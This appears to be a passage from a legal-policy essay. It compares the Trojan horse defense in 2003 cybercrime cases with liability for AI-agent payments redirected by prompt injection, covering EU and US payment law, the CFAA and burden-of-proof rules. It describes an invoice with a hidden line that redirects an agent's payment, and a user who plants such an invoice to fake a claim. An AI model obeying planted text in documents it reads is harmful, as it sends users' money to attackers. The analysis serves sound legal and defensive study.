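A Trojan horse is a program that looks useful but hides a malicious function, such as letting an outsider control the computer. *The Trojan Horse Defense in Cybercrime Cases* (Brenner, Carrier and Henninger, 2005) describes four defendants, none of them convicted, who blamed malicious software in 2003. Three were British and blamed Trojan horses, and the fourth was American and blamed a virus.

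| Defendant | Accusation | Evidence about malware | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karl Schofield | Possessing indecent images of children | An expert found a Trojan and held it responsible for the images | Prosecutors dropped the charges |
| Julian Green | Possessing 172 such images | A defense expert found 11 Trojans | Prosecutors offered no evidence |
| Aaron Caffrey | Attacking the Port of Houston's computers | Examiners found attack tools but no Trojan | A jury acquitted him |
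| Eugene Pitts (Alabama) | Underreporting more than $630,000 of income | Pitts blamed a virus, which had not affected his clients' tax returns | A jury acquitted him |

The prosecutor in Green's case disputed the defense expert's conclusions, but the computer's history did not rule out that someone else had put the images there.

Caffrey's case is the most troubling because the evidence against him was the strongest. Both sides agreed that the attack, in September 2001, came from his home computer. The prosecution said he hit the port by mistake while targeting a chat-room user who had insulted Americans. Neil Barrett, an expert witness for the prosecution, found the attack program, logs of it running, and chat messages in which Caffrey apparently discussed the attack. He found no altered logs and no sign that anyone had used a secure-deletion tool. Caffrey testified that a Trojan could have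 erased itself, and the jury acquitted him after three hours. *Caffrey acquittal a setback for cybercrime prosecutions* (The Register, 2003) reports that his own barrister asked how the prosecution could ever prove that someone had not been the victim of a Trojan.

Brenner and colleagues conclude that the malware defense in effect makes the prosecution prove a negative beyond a reasonable doubt. They would expect a defendant to offer at least some evidence that malware was on the computer, that someone else had put it there and that the defendant didn't know. The prosecution could then investigate whether that malware could have done what the defendant is charged with. Because this technical work takes time, they also want defendants to give notice of the defense before trial, as more than 40 US states require for alibis. They accept that some defendants who blame malware will be telling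 the truth, but warn that a guilty one could deliberately leave a computer unprotected to have an excuse.

They suspected that the defense would lose its force as the public learned more about computers. Steel (2014), in *Technical Soddi Defenses* (SODDI stands for "some other dude did it"), found no published US criminal case over the following decade in which it was the main defense and the defendant was acquitted. In *United States v. Gardner*, the court excluded an expert's theory about a hacker because the defendant supported it only with speculation. In the case of Matthew Bandy, a teenager, the malware on his computer had arrived after the offense and could not have secretly downloaded the images.

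The excuse can still be true despite these results. Julie Amero, a substitute teacher in Connecticut, was at first unable to present her theory that malware had shown pornography to her class, and a jury convicted her. Independent experts later found advertising software on the computer and concluded that the prosecution's expert had been wrong. A court vacated the conviction, though she eventually pleaded guilty to disorderly conduct.

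### How far the comparison holds for agents

Caffrey was in much the same position as a user who disowns a payment made by their agent. Everyone agreed which machine had acted, and he blamed a stranger nobody could identify. The Bandy case also has a parallel, since an injection in the inbox doesn't explain a payment if the agent ignored the injection or read it only after paying.

The comparison is weaker on evidence. Caffrey's supposed Trojan could have wiped itself from his disk, but planted text stays in a log that the agent can't edit. A complete log therefore makes an invented injection easier to expose than an invented Trojan. Without a log, the user may be worse off than Caffrey, because the text may have been on someone else's website and there is no disk to examine.

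A dishonest user can also plant evidence of an injection. Suppose the user emails their own inbox from a throwaway address, attaching an invoice with a hidden line that redirects the payment to a friend. The log would contain the line, and if an investigator removed the line and reran the step, the agent might well no longer pay the friend. Both would be accurate evidence that the line caused the payment. To discover the fraud, the investigator would also have to find out who sent the email and whether the user knew the owner of the receiving account.

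Another difference is that an agent can go wrong without an attacker. If the law made users prove an injection, an honest user in case D would have no claim, because no injection occurred. It makes more sense to ask whether the user authorized the payment and leave the reason for the error to a later dispute.

The standard of proof also differs between criminal and civil cases. If the evidence leaves a 10% chance that an outsider was responsible, a jury that must be sure of guilt should acquit. In an ordinary civil dispute, where the more probable account wins, the user would lose even if the bank had the burden of proof. Caffrey's acquittal is therefore a poor guide to how a bank or a civil court would treat the same story.

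### The European rule on payments

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2015/2366* (2015), known as PSD2, puts most of the burden on the payment provider, which is usually the bank. When a user denies having authorized a payment, Article 72 requires the provider to prove that the payment was authenticated and accurately recorded, and that no technical fault or other deficiency in its service affected it. A record that someone used the payment instrument is "not necessarily" enough to prove that the user authorized the payment, acted fraudulently, or was grossly negligent. The provider must supply supporting evidence to prove fraud or gross negligence.

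A valid token is therefore not enough for the bank to win, as it would be under the strictest form of the credential view. But the bank can argue that the user consented in advance. The European Banking Authority points to Article 64(2), under which payers give consent in the form they have agreed with their provider. If the user agreed that any payment from the agent below a certain limit would count as authorized, the payment in case C may qualify. If the agreement required the user to approve each payment on a phone, the bank would have to show that the user did so. A signed mandate would make either agreement easier to prove, but would not show whether the agent had followed a third party's instructions.

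An agent company that starts payments from accounts held at other banks may also bear a burden of proof. If it counts as a "payment initiation service provider", it must show that its own part of the process worked properly. A user could argue that an agent is deficient if it follows a stranger's instructions. The company could answer that its payment system carried out the agent's request correctly. The directive's wording doesn't clearly favor either side.

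The EU is replacing these rules with a new Payment Services Regulation. According to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026), the Council adopted its position in late October 2026, and the European Parliament has provisionally scheduled its vote for 14 December. If the regulation is published in early 2027, its main refund rules will start to apply between November 2028 and January 2029.

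The new regulation still requires providers to refund unauthorized payments, normally by the end of the next business day. Freshfields, a law firm, reports that a provider with objectively justified suspicions of fraud by the payer may take up to 15 business days, but must explain the delay in writing and investigate. This gives providers time to check a suspicious claim of injection, but it also makes some real victims wait longer for their refunds.

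The regulation also gives consumers a right to a refund if they make a payment because a fraudster impersonated their bank. That right wouldn't help in case C, where the planted line gives an account number but doesn't pretend to come from the bank. A check that the payee's name matches the account number may help more. Euro-area banks already have to offer this check for euro transfers, and the regulation will extend it to all credit transfers. If the agent enters the plumber's name with the attacker's account number, the bank should notice the mismatch and issue a warning. But if the agent continues without acting on it, the user would be left with a record of a warning they never saw.

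### The American rule

In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, implemented by Regulation E, covers electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. The act also requires the bank to prove that a transfer was authorized, but the definition of an unauthorized transfer makes this easier to prove. According to *Mitigating Risks for Banks, Fintech Companies and Payment Processors*, a transfer is unauthorized only if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit.

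The result changes when a consumer gives an agent credentials to make payments. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), from another law firm, explains that the law then presumes the agent's transfers are authorized, even if they go beyond what the consumer intended. Goodwin applies this to human and AI agents alike. The consumer can still recover if the bank had notice that the agent's access had ended, or if the bank broke its own security procedures.

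A user in case C could probably best argue that the attacker initiated the transfer, using the agent as a tool, and that nobody gave the attacker any credentials. The bank would reply that the agent used the access the user had given it. The bank's reply seems stronger under the present rules, but it was easier to justify when users gave access to a relative or an employee, who couldn't be hijacked by a sentence in an invoice.

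The table assumes that the payment came from a consumer's bank account and that the user had given the agent standing access.

| | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Case A: the user named the account and now denies it | Authorized, but the bank needs evidence beyond the record of the login | Authorized |
| Case B: the agent took the account from the invoice | Probably authorized, because the user asked for the invoice to be paid | Authorized |
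| Case C: the agent obeyed the planted line | Depends on the form of consent the user agreed with the bank | Presumed authorized because the agent had access |
| Case D: the agent paid another supplier | As in case C | As in case C, and the user may have benefited if they owed that supplier money |

Lawyers and companies disagree about how settled the American answer is. Goodwin considers the law on disputes between users and their banks largely settled, while Backbase, which sells banking software, says in *AI in banking* that whether an AI agent counts as an authorized delegate is an open question. Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) warns that banks may end up carrying the risk of agents' errors, partly because Regulation E also covers "incorrect" transfers. That argument is weaker if the bank sent the exact amount requested to the requested account. Goodwin's position follows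 the regulation's text more closely, but it fits a shared password better than a restricted token. If a token allows payment only to the plumber's account and the bank pays someone else, the user has a good case that the bank broke its own procedures.

The limits on a consumer's loss apply only to "unauthorized" payments. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) puts these limits at typically $50 for credit cards and up to $500 for debit cards and other electronic transfers, provided that the consumer gives adequate notice. A user who loses $300 and reports it late could therefore bear the whole amount, even if the payment is found to be unauthorized. According to Chargeflow (2026), a company that handles payment disputes, Visa's rules of October 2026 gave agent platforms new duties but created no separate rules for disputes.

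Goodwin thinks the greater risk is in disputes between users and the platform that initiates the payment. Such a platform might also have a bank's duties. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* define a financial institution to include anyone who issues an access device and agrees with a consumer to provide electronic transfers. It is uncertain whether an agent's token is an access device in this sense.

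### The person who planted the text

The victim may not be able to find the attacker, who is the obvious person to pay. Even if the police do, the main American computer-crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, fits injections poorly. Khanna argues in *Ignore Prior Instructions*, a student article in the Cornell Policy Review, that injections fall into a gap in the Act. Several of its offenses require someone to access a computer without authorization or to exceed their authorized access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court interpreted exceeding authorized access narrowly and asked whether the "gates" to a part of the system were up or down for that person. An attacker who writes on their own website doesn't pass through any gate, and the agent enters the user's account with valid credentials.

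Another offense in the act covers anyone who knowingly transmits a "program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damages a computer without authorization. Khanna doubts whether ordinary language counts, and whether the attacker caused the transmission when an agent made decisions in between. The first doubt seems weak, because a sentence is surely information. The damage requirement is a bigger obstacle in case C, because the act defines damage as harm to data or systems, and an unwanted payment leaves both intact. An injection that made the agent delete backups would fit the offense much better.

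Khanna also compares prompt injection to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an ordinary web form. Anyone may use the form, but the legal scholar Orin Kerr considers such attacks unauthorized because they abuse its intended function. A court could reason the same way about an invoice that contains an injection. Khanna would rather have Congress amend the act to cover someone who makes an authorized system act outside its user's objectives. That would close the gap, but the amendment would need an intent requirement, or it might cover a website owner whose harmless text confuses an agent.

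The gap also matters less for theft than for spying. US wire fraud law covers schemes to obtain money by deception over electronic communications and doesn't require access to a computer. A prosecutor might have to argue, though, that deceiving the agent deceived its user. Britain's Computer Misuse Act, under which Caffrey stood trial, applies to someone who causes a computer to perform a function to gain unauthorized access, which describes many injections fairly well.

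Whatever the offense, the prosecutor has to prove who wrote the injected instruction. A seller accused of hiding one on a product page can say that a hacker put it there, the same argument as the Trojan horse defense. A user's refund therefore shouldn't depend on the attacker's conviction.

### Where to put the burden

The argument for putting the burden of proof on the user is that the user knows what they asked for. This rule would also deter false denials and encourage users to limit their agents' access, which are the same reasons for attributing purchases to the user.

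But users are badly placed to prove an injection. *Trojan Defense Revisited* (2020) makes this point about malware, saying that suspects have no realistic chance of discovering or documenting it themselves. The expert analysis they need can be prohibitively expensive. If the developer holds the only log, requiring users to prove the injection also rewards the developer for deleting the log quickly, since the missing record would count against the user.

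The deployer, the company that offers the agent to the user, can improve the agent's defenses, and bearing the burden of proof gives it a reason to do so. It can also spread the losses over many customers. But the deployer might respond by asking for approval so often that the agent saves little time, or by refusing unusual but honest payments. The rule would also attract false claims, especially if the deployer had no right to investigate them.

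Khanna proposes a milder version, in which deployers would be liable only if they failed to take reasonable precautions. The precedent is a 2003 settlement between the US Federal Trade Commission and the clothing company Guess over its failure to guard against attacks such as SQL injection. This rule avoids making deployers insure every payment, but a user would have to prove what precautions the deployer neglected, which may be harder than proving the injection.

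Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 users disown payments and 700 of them are honest. If users must prove their claims and only a tenth of the honest ones can, 630 honest users lose money they should have recovered. If the company must disprove the claims and can do so for a third of the false ones, 200 dishonest users get refunds. Shifting the burden of proof replaces wrongly denied refunds with wrongly granted ones, whereas better records reduce both.

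This is the main argument for putting the burden on whoever holds the log. Rasch (2004), a former head of the US Justice Department's computer crime unit, suggested audit logs and strong authentication to protect against the problems raised by the Trojan horse defense. A court or regulator could strengthen the incentive to keep logs by assuming that a missing log would have supported the user. Companies would then store records for as long as disputes were likely. The drawbacks are the cost, the privacy risk of keeping people's emails and invoices for months, and the temptation for a company to edit a log only it controls.

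The rule also needs an exception for software such as OpenClaw, which runs on the user's own computer. The user holds the log and could delete or alter it before making a claim. It would be reasonable to expect the user to produce the log, with some allowance for records the software deletes by default.

The burden could shift between the parties. The user would first have to deny the payment promptly and hand over the original request and any relevant emails, much as Brenner and colleagues want defendants to give notice. The deployer would then have to produce its log, and would lose if it had kept none. If the log showed a payment outside the user's request, the user would get a refund unless the bank or deployer had specific evidence of fraud, such as a link between the user and the recipient. An honest user in case D could then recover the money without finding an attacker. The user who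 had emailed the planted invoice to their own inbox would also get a refund, unless someone had looked into who sent the email.
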